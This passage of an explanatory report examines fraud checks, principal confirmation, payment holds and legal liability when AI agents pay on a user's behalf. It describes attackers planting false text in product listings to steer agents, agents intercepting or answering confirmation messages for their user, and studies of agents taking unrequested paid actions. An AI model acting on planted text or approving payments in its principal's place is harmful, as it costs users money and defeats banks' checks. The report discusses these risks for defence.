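An agent might use the name check better than a person does. A developer could make the agent stop whenever the names differ, while Ruth might carry on when a man on the phone tells her the mismatch is a computer error. The agent's software would have to enforce this rule outside the language model, or the caller could persuade the agent too.

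Warnings are less likely to work when an agent makes the payment. About 15 of the payment firms in Frontier's data had changed their messages and warnings since 2023, and some had tested different wordings for different scams and amounts. A warning works by making the customer think again, but if the agent clicks "continue", Ruth never has that chance. The bank could require the agent to show her the warning, but it would have to trust the agent to do so or contact her another way.

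More intrusive checks stop payments, but many of those payments may be legitimate. One firm began requiring a card reader for customers' first payment to a merchant through Open Banking, a system that lets another company's app start a payment from a bank account. The share of payments completed then fell by about 10 percentage points, according to data a stakeholder gave Frontier. The same drop across the illustrative million purchases would leave about 100,000 uncompleted, at least 98,000 of them legitimate. Many of the customers may have paid by card instead.

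Open Banking is also the closest existing parallel to an agent that starts a payment from outside the bank's app. One payment firm told Frontier that its controls on these payments were weaker because it could not see "some of the key risk indicators". The industry body Open Banking (2026) reports that deceiving customers remains the main way criminals commit this fraud. A bank dealing with Ruth's agent would be missing the same indicators, and it also could not observe Ruth's own behaviour directly, because the agent would be acting for her.

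Behavioural signals, such as hesitation or a long pause halfway through a transfer, could in principle reveal that a customer is being deceived. BioCatch, which sells technology to detect these signals, and its partner Nasdaq Verafin write in the foreword to the UK Finance report that behavioural data finds subtle anomalies even when the login is valid. They report a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions, but give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The rise supports the need for better screening, but a bank would still want a controlled test before buying the technology.

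### Measuring performance when the answers arrive late

To judge a screening system, a bank needs to know which payments were really unauthorised, and finding out takes time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system. The card company had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within the first day. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), confirming a possible problem can take six months or more after it is noticed.

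Measuring a system's detection rate too early makes it look higher than it is. In the illustrative million purchases, the check flagged 1,600 unauthorised orders and missed 400. If the bank confirms the flagged orders at once but after a day has heard about only 30% of the missed ones, or 120, it will calculate a detection rate of 1,600 out of 1,720, or 93%. The true rate is 80%.

Estimates of the change in UK fraud can depend heavily on the choice of date. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* found that authorised fraud over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after banks had to start reimbursing most victims in October 2024. The trade body UK Finance (2026) replied that its own figures rose by 19% in 2025.

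Frontier dated each fraud by when the customer made the payment, while UK Finance used the date the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also counts international and business payments, which fall outside the reimbursement scheme. It argues that Frontier's method misses scams that victims discover late, and says romance scam victims can make 9.7 payments on average before they realise. This is a fair point about recent months, but closure dates mix payments from different periods, so they are a poor way to judge a check that a bank switched on in January. To judge that check, the bank should group payments by payment date and update each group as complaints arrive. It can then compare January's payments after six months with the previous January's at the same stage.

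Waiting longer doesn't reveal missed fraud that customers never report. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that a company learns about fraud it didn't flag only if a customer reports it, and some customers rarely check their statements. If only half of the 400 missed orders ever led to a complaint, the check would appear to catch 89% of unauthorised purchases. Customers like Ruth in case three would hardly ever complain.

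Declined orders leave another gap, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the shop had accepted them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. If outcomes are reported late for reasons unrelated to the system's decision or to whether the payment was fraudulent, the measured performance is out of date but not biased. It becomes biased when either factor affects which outcomes are reported. UK firms report that they prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026. The accuracy of such a figure depends on how well they confirmed that the payments they blocked were fraudulent.

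Random audits can fill both gaps. A shop could accept a small random share of cheap flagged orders, at its own risk, to learn how many were good. It could also pick some unflagged orders at random and ask the principals whether they wanted them. The second audit needs a large sample, because the illustrative check leaves only 400 bad orders among about 988,000 unflagged ones, and asking 10,000 principals would turn up about four. The shop would learn more by sampling heavily among orders that were almost flagged, then adjusting for the uneven sampling when it estimates how many bad orders the check missed.

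Even a confirmed loss may not be fraud. In Srivastava and Paul's benchmark, about 20% of payments fail and agents usually retry them. Many of these retries cause a second charge without anyone being dishonest. The check for double payments flagged 410 of the 411 sessions with an accidental double payment and every session in which a seller caused one on purpose, so a flag doesn't show whether the double payment was deliberate.

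Catching an accidental double payment saves the customer money, but a bank that counts it as detected fraud will overestimate its ability to stop criminals. The checks flagged 99% of accidental losses but fewer than half of the attacks. Srivastava and Paul score the two separately because a combined figure would hide this difference. For agent purchases, a bank could also keep separate counts of stolen credentials, purchases outside the principal's limits, false information that misled the agent, and scams that deceived the principal.

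Sorting complaints this way requires more than a customer's word. Srivastava and Paul expect false claims that an agent acted without authorisation to become the main kind of fraud wherever customers can reverse payments. If a bank accepts such a claim and records the purchase as unauthorised, the next version of its score will be trained on that false record and will rate similar orders from honest customers' agents as more suspicious.

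## Contacting the principal and holding the transaction

When software flags the $240 order, the shop can ask Ruth, through a channel the agent doesn't control, whether she authorised it. This independent confirmation works well in cases one and two, because Ruth will say that she ordered nothing, or that her limit is $100.

### How to ask

Suppose Ruth's agent tells her bank to send $4,000 to a roofer she has never paid before. Before calling her to confirm, the bank should take her phone number from its own records, never from the payment request, and check when that number last changed. If it changed last week through the agent's login, the bank should try the old number.

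The employee should then tell Ruth the payee, the amount and the purpose, and ask whether she requested the payment. For example, the employee could say that the agent wants to send $4,000 to this roofer as a deposit on repairs. If the bank only asks her to approve "a pending transaction", she has nothing to check. Software agents' approval requests often leave out the details users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and traced 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed requests. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

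For a large payment, the employee can ask Ruth what the money is for before reading out the agent's explanation, then compare the two. Telling Ruth anything the bank knows and she doesn't, such as that the roofer's account is a week old, also helps. In case three, a marketplace could tell her that the $60 product is still on sale, which would probably stop the $95 order.

The bank should record the time, the number it called, the question and the principal's answer. Her "yes" covers only this payee and this amount, so the bank should ask again if the account number changes. If she approves on her phone with a passkey, the bank can include the signature in the record.

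Ruth may not answer, perhaps because she is asleep, so the bank needs a rule for what to do then. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched OpenAI's Operator agent at work, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. Treating silence as approval is reasonable when someone is sitting at the screen, but it is a bad rule for an irreversible payment. The bank could try a second channel and keep the payment pending until a stated deadline. If Ruth still hasn't answered by then, it could cancel the payment and tell her why.

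Ruth also has good reason to distrust a stranger who phones about her money. The employee should invite her to hang up and call the number on the back of her card, and shouldn't ask for a password or one-time code.

### When the agent answers for the principal

A confirmation request is useless if it goes to an agent that handles Ruth's messages, since the agent may simply answer yes for her.

| Channel | How the agent could interfere | What would make it safer |
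|---|---|---|
| Email | It reads, answers or deletes the message | Ruth gives it no access to that mailbox |
| Text message with a code | It reads the code and types it in | The texts go to a phone the agent can't read |
| Phone call | A voice assistant answers or screens the call | Ruth answers herself, and the bank has a way to recognise her |
| Message in the bank's app | It operates the app and taps "approve" | The app requires a fingerprint or face scan |
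| Passkey prompt | It misleads her about what she is approving | The prompt itself shows the payee and amount |
| Visit to a branch | It can't easily interfere | Ruth is able to travel |

Security questions offer little protection here. An agent that has read Ruth's email for a year may be able to answer questions about her last three purchases, her mother's maiden name and her first school.

The bank usually doesn't know which of these channels the agent can use, and a shop knows even less. One easy solution is for the bank to ask Ruth, when she first links an agent to her account, to choose one channel that she won't let the agent use. To change that channel later, she should have to appear in person, or at least wait a few days after the bank sends a warning to the old one.

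### Approval by habit

Even when the question reaches the principal, she may say yes without thinking. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose AI agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

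A test with planted dangers gives better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic showed testers 1,053 disguised dangerous commands and that they caught 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for letting software do the reviewing, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The company's other data are more encouraging, because users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, though plans may also contain more to object to.

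Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents are probably less careful than these figures suggest. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A call from the bank about a $4,000 transfer is unusual, so the principal is more likely to consider it carefully.

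Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people more like Ruth, with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance. One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

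The table shows how often participants approved an unrequested action when the system asked them about it.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model flagged it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
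| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Every request described the action in plain language, including any amount, so clear wording isn't enough to stop people from approving actions they didn't ask for. Habit can't fully explain the approvals, because the people who faced the most requests approved the fewest unrequested actions. The study took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. Many participants may have thought insurance was a good idea, and they weren't spending their own money.

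The third group's high rate is harder to interpret. These participants saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, so the count excluded the strictest people, who had chosen "never". Yan also kept recruiting for this group after random assignment had ended. Still, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the group as a whole blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%. The group that decided everything case by case blocked about 60%. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

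For a shop or bank, a "yes" from the principal is therefore good evidence that she doesn't object at that moment, but weaker evidence that she asked for the purchase. The employee could ask Ruth separately whether she requested it and whether she objects to it now. Third parties should also ask sparingly, because a screening system with many false alarms will send Ruth needless questions, and she will probably give less attention to the one that matters.

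A recent mistake may make people more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers put defects into short programs from a coding agent and had participants check the programs. Failures seemed to prompt some participants to look more closely again. The study doesn't establish how reliable or lasting this effect is.

### Trusted contacts for a deceived principal

In case four, the man on the phone has persuaded Ruth that she must pay. If the bank calls her on the right number and reads out the right payee and amount, she will confirm both. Independent confirmation then gives the bank a record that she approved the fraudulent payment.

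The bank can ask why she is paying and tell her how similar stories have turned out, as trained staff already do. If that fails, it could speak to someone who isn't under the caller's influence. Privacy law used to make this difficult for US financial firms. In January 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), whose members are state and provincial regulators, adopted a Model Act that states could copy (NASAA, 2016). It gives stockbrokers and investment advisers two powers when they reasonably believe that somebody is exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or a younger adult covered by state protective services.

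First, the firm may tell a person the customer named beforehand, usually called a trusted contact. This person can't move money or give orders on the account. Ruth's daughter could ring her mother, ask about the caller, and tell the bank that Ruth is frightened. The firm isn't allowed to contact anyone it suspects of taking part, which matters because the trusted contact is often a relative.

NASAA (2025) cites an estimate that at most 25% of brokerage customers have named a trusted contact, although brokers must make reasonable efforts to get one. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, proposes in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* to let firms say "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact", in the hope that more customers will name one. If a customer uses an AI agent, the firm should store the contact's number where the agent can't change it.

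### Temporary holds

The Model Act's second power is to delay a payment out of the account. The firm must first begin an internal review and must then keep to a timetable, counted in business days:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 days after the payment request | The firm has told the state securities regulator and adult protective services, and has written to everyone authorised to use the account, except suspects |
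| 7 days after the payment request | The firm has reported the results of its review to both agencies |
| 15 days after the hold began | The hold ends, unless an agency asks for longer |
| 25 days after the hold began | An extended hold ends, unless a court prolongs it |

The hold ends sooner if the firm decides the payment is safe. A firm that acts in good faith and with reasonable care can't be sued for the delay. Firms can choose whether to use either power, but they must report a reasonable suspicion to the two agencies.

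The exception for suspects would need adapting for software. If the bank suspects Ruth's agent and emails Ruth about the hold, the agent may read the email. The Model Act lets a firm stop money from leaving the account, but not delay the sale of shares within it. NASAA's drafters preferred to have the money held in escrow, and thought that delaying trades could conflict with federal law. Some states do allow firms to delay trades. NASAA's review found that firms rarely did so, but that every reported case involved exploitation.

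Thirty-five states had adopted all or part of the Model Act by 2025. Ruth's ordinary bank may still lack these powers, because most states gave them only to firms that deal in securities. Rininger (2023) lists six states that extended them beyond those firms: Delaware, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Washington.

Many people who use AI agents are also too young for these laws to cover. FINRA has proposed a short hold, or "speed bump," for suspected fraud against customers of any age. It first suggested a limit of five business days, but the version it sent to the federal securities regulator in August 2026 allows ten, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). FINRA also wants to extend its maximum hold for vulnerable customers from 55 business days to 145. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports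 short delays but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts, as InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports.

### Whether the Model Act reduced abuse

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2023), in *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse*, measured what happened after states gave firms these powers. Thirty states had similar provisions by the end of 2020. Because states introduced them at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a state after adoption with the change over the same months in states that hadn't adopted them. They used monthly counts of the reports of suspected elder financial exploitation that firms send to the US Treasury, covering 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for the national rise in reports. Before adoption,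 reports had followed similar trends in both groups of states.

Reports fell after adoption, compared with what the other states' experience would predict. That doesn't necessarily mean abuse fell, because a call to a trusted contact might show that a payment was innocent and make a report unnecessary. The researchers therefore also examined FBI data on police-recorded financial crimes in which the victim lost money, comparing victims over 65 with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. The older group's losses became less frequent relative to the younger group's, especially for crimes involving more than about $700.

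The full draft by Carlin and colleagues from August 2022 gives these estimates:

| Measure | Fall per month | As a share of the average | As a share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury reports per county, whole period after adoption | 0.186 | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Treasury reports per county, first year | 0.115 | 9% | 3% |
| Treasury reports per county, second year | 0.296 | 23% | 7% |
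| FBI crimes per state, first year | about 2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| FBI crimes per state, second year | about 3.7 | 7.2% | 6.1% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. A standard deviation measures how widely the counts vary. Counties averaged 1.3 Treasury reports a month, with a standard deviation of 4.1, because a few large counties had many reports and most had none. The same fall is therefore a much smaller share of the standard deviation than of the average. An earlier draft gives falls of 7% and 15% of a standard deviation by the second and fourth years, which are not percentage falls in abuse.

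Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, an article from the university of two of the researchers, states that the Model Act cut abuse by 15%. This figure is the fall in reports as a share of the average number of reports, and firms report only a small fraction of all cases. The percentage also depends on the baseline. The second-year fall of 0.296 reports a month is about 12% of the 2.4 that the average county had by the end of the study.

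The FBI figures are a closer measure of actual abuse, and they suggest a more modest effect. They could still overstate it if some thieves switched to victims in their early sixties, since that would widen the gap between the two age groups without reducing crime.

The effect on Treasury reports was stronger in counties where older people seemed more isolated, judging by either sparser Facebook friendships among residents or fewer religious congregations per person. These are county-level measures, so they don't prove that the isolated individuals were the ones who benefited, but a watchful adviser plausibly matters most to someone with few other people around.

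Brokers seemed to make less difference than investment advisers. Reports fell more in counties with more advisers per person, but the number of brokers had no statistically clear effect once the researchers accounted for advisers. About 85% of advisers are also registered as brokers, so the two are hard to separate. But advisers often manage a client's money for years, while many brokers handle single transactions for a commission, so advisers are better placed to notice an odd request. A shop that sells Ruth a kettle once a year is even less likely to notice one than a broker.

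### Deterring relatives and deterring attackers who use software

These laws can work by detection, when a firm notices and stops a suspicious payment, or by deterrence, when a would-be thief decides not to try. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms there settled nine in ten cases by reaching a trusted contact and used a hold only as a last resort. Early national figures in InvestmentNews' *NASAA says model law is working to fight senior financial abuse* also show few holds, with 57 delayed payments among 426 reports.

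Deterrence probably contributed too. Bole (2025), writing for Boston College, says professionals told customers' families about the new laws. A son who knows that his mother's adviser can now call his sister may decide not to exploit his mother. The fall in reports also grew over time, which is consistent with word spreading, but firms were training staff and collecting trusted contacts during that period. Carlin and colleagues think both mechanisms played a part, but their data can't show how much each contributed.

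This deterrent would be much weaker against a stranger using software. The son can steal only from his mother, and he could lose his inheritance or his freedom if an attempt fails. Someone who plants false text in product listings can reach thousands of agents and risks little when one purchase fails. Suppose the text earns the attacker $500 from one agent in every thousand, an average of 50 cents per attempt. If holds stopped nine out of ten of these thefts, the average would fall to five cents, and the attack would still be profitable if each attempt cost one cent.

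Carlin and colleagues found no fall in reports from money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, which mostly report overseas scams. This fits the idea that distant strangers are hard to deter. But there may also have been no fall because these companies employ few of the brokers and advisers who received the new powers.

Deterrence should work better on people and companies that are easy to identify. A marketplace seller may have years of good reviews to lose, and the company behind an agent would be embarrassed if banks kept stopping the agent's payments. Against anonymous attackers, holds have to work mainly by detection.

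### When a delay is worth its cost

A hold makes sense when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay and the phone call:

p × s × L > (1 − p) × d + k

p is the probability that Ruth would refuse the payment if she knew the facts, and s is the probability that the hold would then stop it. L is the unrecoverable loss if the payment goes through. The delay costs d if the payment is legitimate, and contacting Ruth costs k. The figures in these two examples are illustrative.

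| | $95 household order | $15,000 transfer to a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Ruth would refuse (p) | 14% | 5% |
| Chance that the hold stops a bad payment (s) | 70% | 50% |
| Loss that nobody could recover (L) | $40, since she can return most goods | $15,000 |
| Expected saving | $3.92 | $375 |
| Cost of delaying a good payment (d) | $5 | $50 |
| Cost of contacting Ruth (k) | $2.50 | $10 |
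| Expected cost | $6.80 | $57.50 |
| Probability of refusal needed to justify a hold | 23% | 0.8% |

The bank should hold the transfer, even though it is probably legitimate and less suspicious than the $95 order. The shop shouldn't hold the order; it can send the goods at once and give Ruth an easy way to cancel or return them, preferably in a message the agent can't delete.

Even a large payment may not be worth holding if a delay would be expensive. If the $15,000 is a deposit on a house and Ruth will lose $5,000 unless it arrives today, the bank should hold it only if it thinks there is at least about a 40% chance that she would refuse it. The bank should still phone her immediately, because a ten-minute call won't make the deposit late.

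A hold should also last no longer than its purpose requires. When NASAA asked regulators whether 15 business days was enough, none said they needed more time to reach the customer. Those who wanted longer holds gave other reasons, such as getting information from third parties. Adult protective services take 52.6 days on average to complete an investigation. Asking Ruth whether she told her agent to pay a roofer should rarely take more than a day.

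## Deciding to honour or refuse, and who bears the loss

Ruth may not answer the bank's call in time, and a shop can't phone her about every $95 order. The third party then has to decide, without being sure, whether to honour the agent's request. If it honours a bad request, the law determines whether Ruth, the shop, the bank or someone else pays.

### When a third party may rely on an agent

US courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Under its rules, an agent with actual authority binds the principal, and an agent with only apparent authority can too. Apparent authority exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did.

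Suppose Ruth's son has ordered from her grocer for a year, and she has paid every bill. She then privately tells him to spend no more than $100, and he orders $240 of food. The grocer can probably make her pay, because her earlier payments gave it good reason to think he could place such an order. The son's assurances alone wouldn't be enough, just as the stranger in case one can't give himself authority by announcing that he shops for Ruth.

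The grocer's belief also has to be reasonable at the time of the order. If the son asks for $2,000 in gift cards sent to another state, a year of grocery orders doesn't justify relying on him. A careful grocer would ask Ruth, and one who doesn't may lose the right to make her pay. The same applies if the grocer knows about the $100 limit or has good reason to think the son is spending her money on himself. Lawyers call this a duty to inquire. The grocer can also avoid the risk by refusing the order.

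Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Ruth tells her son to stop shopping for her, the grocer may keep relying on him until it has a reason to doubt his authority, so she needs to tell the grocer too.

If Ruth doesn't have to pay, the grocer can still sue the son, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. The grocer would not have this protection if a computer program had placed the order, since a program can't be sued and owns nothing.

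### Whether this law reaches software

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning an individual or an organisation that can have legal rights and duties. Its official comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty tool.

Ruth's software can still make contracts for her. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no human reviewed them. But it doesn't specify what happens when the software ignores its user's instructions.

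Treating the software as a tool could leave Ruth worse off than agency law would. A tool has no scope of authority to exceed, so a shop could argue that the $240 order is hers. A court might avoid this result by applying the rules on apparent authority by analogy and asking what the shop reasonably believed. It could also treat the company that provides the software as Ruth's agent, since a company is a legal person, though the provider may well deny being her agent in its terms of service.

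Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. No human at the firm that profited had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. This approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers can't predict what it will buy.

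### The balance struck for powers of attorney

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act protects third parties more generously than the Restatement does. Under Section 119, a bank that accepts in good faith a document that appears to have been signed before a notary may treat it as valid, and treat the agent as acting properly, unless the bank actually knows otherwise. A reason for suspicion doesn't count as knowledge. The bank may also ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, and can rely on the answer without investigating. A company that accepts the document is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows.

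Section 120 deals with unjustified refusals, which can leave an incapacitated person's bills unpaid. A bank has seven business days to accept a power of attorney or ask for a certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. Once it receives what it asked for, it has five more business days to accept. If a bank wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power of attorney and pay the other side's legal costs. States can choose a version that limits this penalty to powers of attorney on a standard form.

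The bank may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't permit the act. When the son plainly has authority but seems to be abusing it, the Act lets the bank refuse if it has reported a good-faith suspicion of abuse to adult protective services, or knows that somebody else has. This gives the bank a reason to alert people who can investigate, rather than just sending the son to another branch.

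No equivalent law requires a bank to accept Ruth's AI agent, so it can turn the agent away without giving a reason. Lawmakers could copy the arrangement by protecting a bank that relies in good faith on a signed mandate and requiring it to justify a refusal. But they would need to change the test of actual knowledge. If screening software flags a payment and no employee reads the warning, it isn't obvious that the bank has actual knowledge. Protecting the bank in this situation would give it a reason to leave warnings unread.

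### Singularis, Philipp and who gave the order

English law has its own version of the duty to inquire, called the Quincecare duty after a 1988 case involving Barclays. A bank must not carry out an agent's payment order while it has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is trying to defraud the customer.

In 2009 the Saudi businessman Maan Al Sanea told Daiwa to pay out about $204 million that it held for Singularis, a company he controlled. He had authority to give such orders, but the company was in serious financial trouble and there were obvious signs that he was misappropriating its money. Daiwa made the payments without proper inquiries. In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held Daiwa liable to the company, but left in place a 25% reduction in damages because the company was partly at fault.

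In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result because the customer gave the order herself. Fraudsters deceived Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that Barclays had no Quincecare duty to stop her, since a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's genuine instructions. Philipp's instruction was genuine even though she had been deceived, unlike an order from a dishonest agent.

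This distinction is hard to apply to software, and no court has settled how to do so. Suppose planted text makes Ruth's agent order an English bank to send £4,000 to a stranger. If a court treats the agent like Al Sanea, the bank must withhold the payment when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the court treats the agent as a tool, like Ruth's phone, the bank could argue that the order came from Ruth and *Philipp* required it to pay. Ruth would reply that she never gave that instruction, which seems the better argument.

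In case four, Ruth is in Philipp's position because she wants the payment made. British regulators have since filled much of this gap. From October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of such scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The scheme covers only transfers within the UK, so it wouldn't have helped Philipp.

### Ruth's four cases under US payment law

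US federal law limits what a customer owes for unauthorised payments, but it defines "unauthorised" differently for credit and debit cards. As PYMNTS notes, a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase therefore depend on the type of card used.

A credit card payment is unauthorised if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Under that rule, apparent authority isn't enough to make a transfer authorised. But if the customer gave somebody her card, code or password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

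According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a customer is usually liable for at most $50 of fraud on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. She can lose more on a debit card if she doesn't report a fraud on her statement within 60 days. The bank pays first, and can often recover a card payment from the shop unless the shop proves that the cardholder authorised it.

The table applies these rules to Ruth, assuming that she deliberately gave her agent access to the card or account.

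| | Credit card | Debit card or bank transfer | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: a stranger's agent uses her card | Unauthorised, so she owes at most $50 and usually nothing | Unauthorised, so she owes little or nothing if she reports it promptly | Very little |
| Case two: her agent spends $240 | Probably authorised, if the shop had good reason to trust the agent | Probably authorised, because she gave the agent access | Whether these rules apply to software, and whether it matters that a wallet or bank held her $100 limit |
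| Case three: a false listing costs her $35 | Authorised, though she may have a claim against the seller | Authorised, with a possible claim against the seller | Whether a lie that only software read counts as deceiving Ruth |
| Case four: a caller persuades her to pay | Authorised | Authorised, so the bank generally doesn't have to refund her | Whether the answer changes if the caller manipulates the agent instead |

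Courts have seen something like case two before. In the 1970s Robert Martin lent his American Express card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held in 1978 that the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges didn't apply, because Martin had voluntarily let the man use the card. Martin said he had also written to American Express asking it to cap the charges at $1,000. Courts have disagreed since then about how much a warning to the card company helps the cardholder.

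The official commentary on Regulation E treats debit cards similarly. If a customer gives her card to a relative or colleague who spends more than she allowed, she bears the whole loss unless she had told the bank that the person was no longer authorised.

It is less clear that this exception covers an AI agent. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided the question. The exception applies to a "person", which can be an individual or an organisation, and Ruth's agent is neither. A bank could reply that she gave access to the company behind the agent, which counts as a person. It could also call the agent her tool, which would make the transfer her own. On either view, Ruth would bear the loss from an ordinary mistake by the agent. She has a better case if a hacker took control of the agent, because she never gave the hacker access.

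In case four, Ruth's loss depends on who places the order. If the caller tricks her into revealing her password and then moves the money himself, the transfer is unauthorised, because the commentary covers access obtained by fraud. Her loss could then be limited to $50. If he persuades her to tell her agent to pay him, the transfer is authorised and she could lose her savings.

The bank has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorised, and a signed mandate could help either side.

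### What the banks' own terms require

In October 2026 several large US banks began restricting AI agents from outside companies. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that these agents could see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) adds that Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and that JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready.

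Despite the bans, banks have found unvetted agents inside accounts, often because customers shared their usernames and passwords, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Several banks then changed their terms to make customers responsible for what these agents do.

Citi (2026) may have the strictest published wording, in a section on outside agents that it added to its online agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against using these agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it ignores her instructions. If the agent leaks her password, Citi also treats anything done by whoever obtains it as authorised. The bank accepts no duty to investigate the agent's authority and tells customers to monitor the agent themselves. The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

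Under terms that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may block some tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Colliander reports that customers must also revoke an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

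JPMorgan Chase has similar terms. Even before the bank's October changes, its *Terms of use* made users responsible when an agent misread their instructions or exceeded its authority. They also required agents to identify themselves, label their traffic, and answer truthfully when asked whether they were human. PNC and Citizens warned their customers in November too.

These terms build on older ones. A clause that Law Insider collected from four earlier banking contracts covers services that download customers' account data, and makes such a service "your agent (not ours)". When a customer appointed a helper, the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated the helper's payments as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". But Wells Fargo let the customer limit what each helper could do, for example to only viewing the account, whereas an outside agent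 with Ruth's password can do whatever she can.

The new terms apply mainly to agents that use a customer's online banking. If Ruth's agent pays a shop with a saved credit card without opening her bank's website, her card agreement and federal card law matter more.

Federal law also limits the terms. A customer can't sign away her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, and carelessness with a password doesn't increase her liability. Citi's rule on exceeded authority mostly matches what Regulation E provides for human helpers. Its rule on leaked passwords looks much weaker for personal accounts, because Regulation E's exception covers the person Ruth gave access to, not a criminal who stole her password from that person. Wells Fargo's demand for proof may also go too far, since Regulation E only requires the customer to notify the bank. Businesses have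 less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts.

The terms allow for some of these limits. Citi's clause on exceeded authority includes the words "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but its sentence on leaked passwords doesn't. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a similar qualification from the bank's agreement. A customer who reads only that she is responsible for everything might never ask for a refund she is entitled to. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in early December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits.

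### Who has a reason to look for misuse

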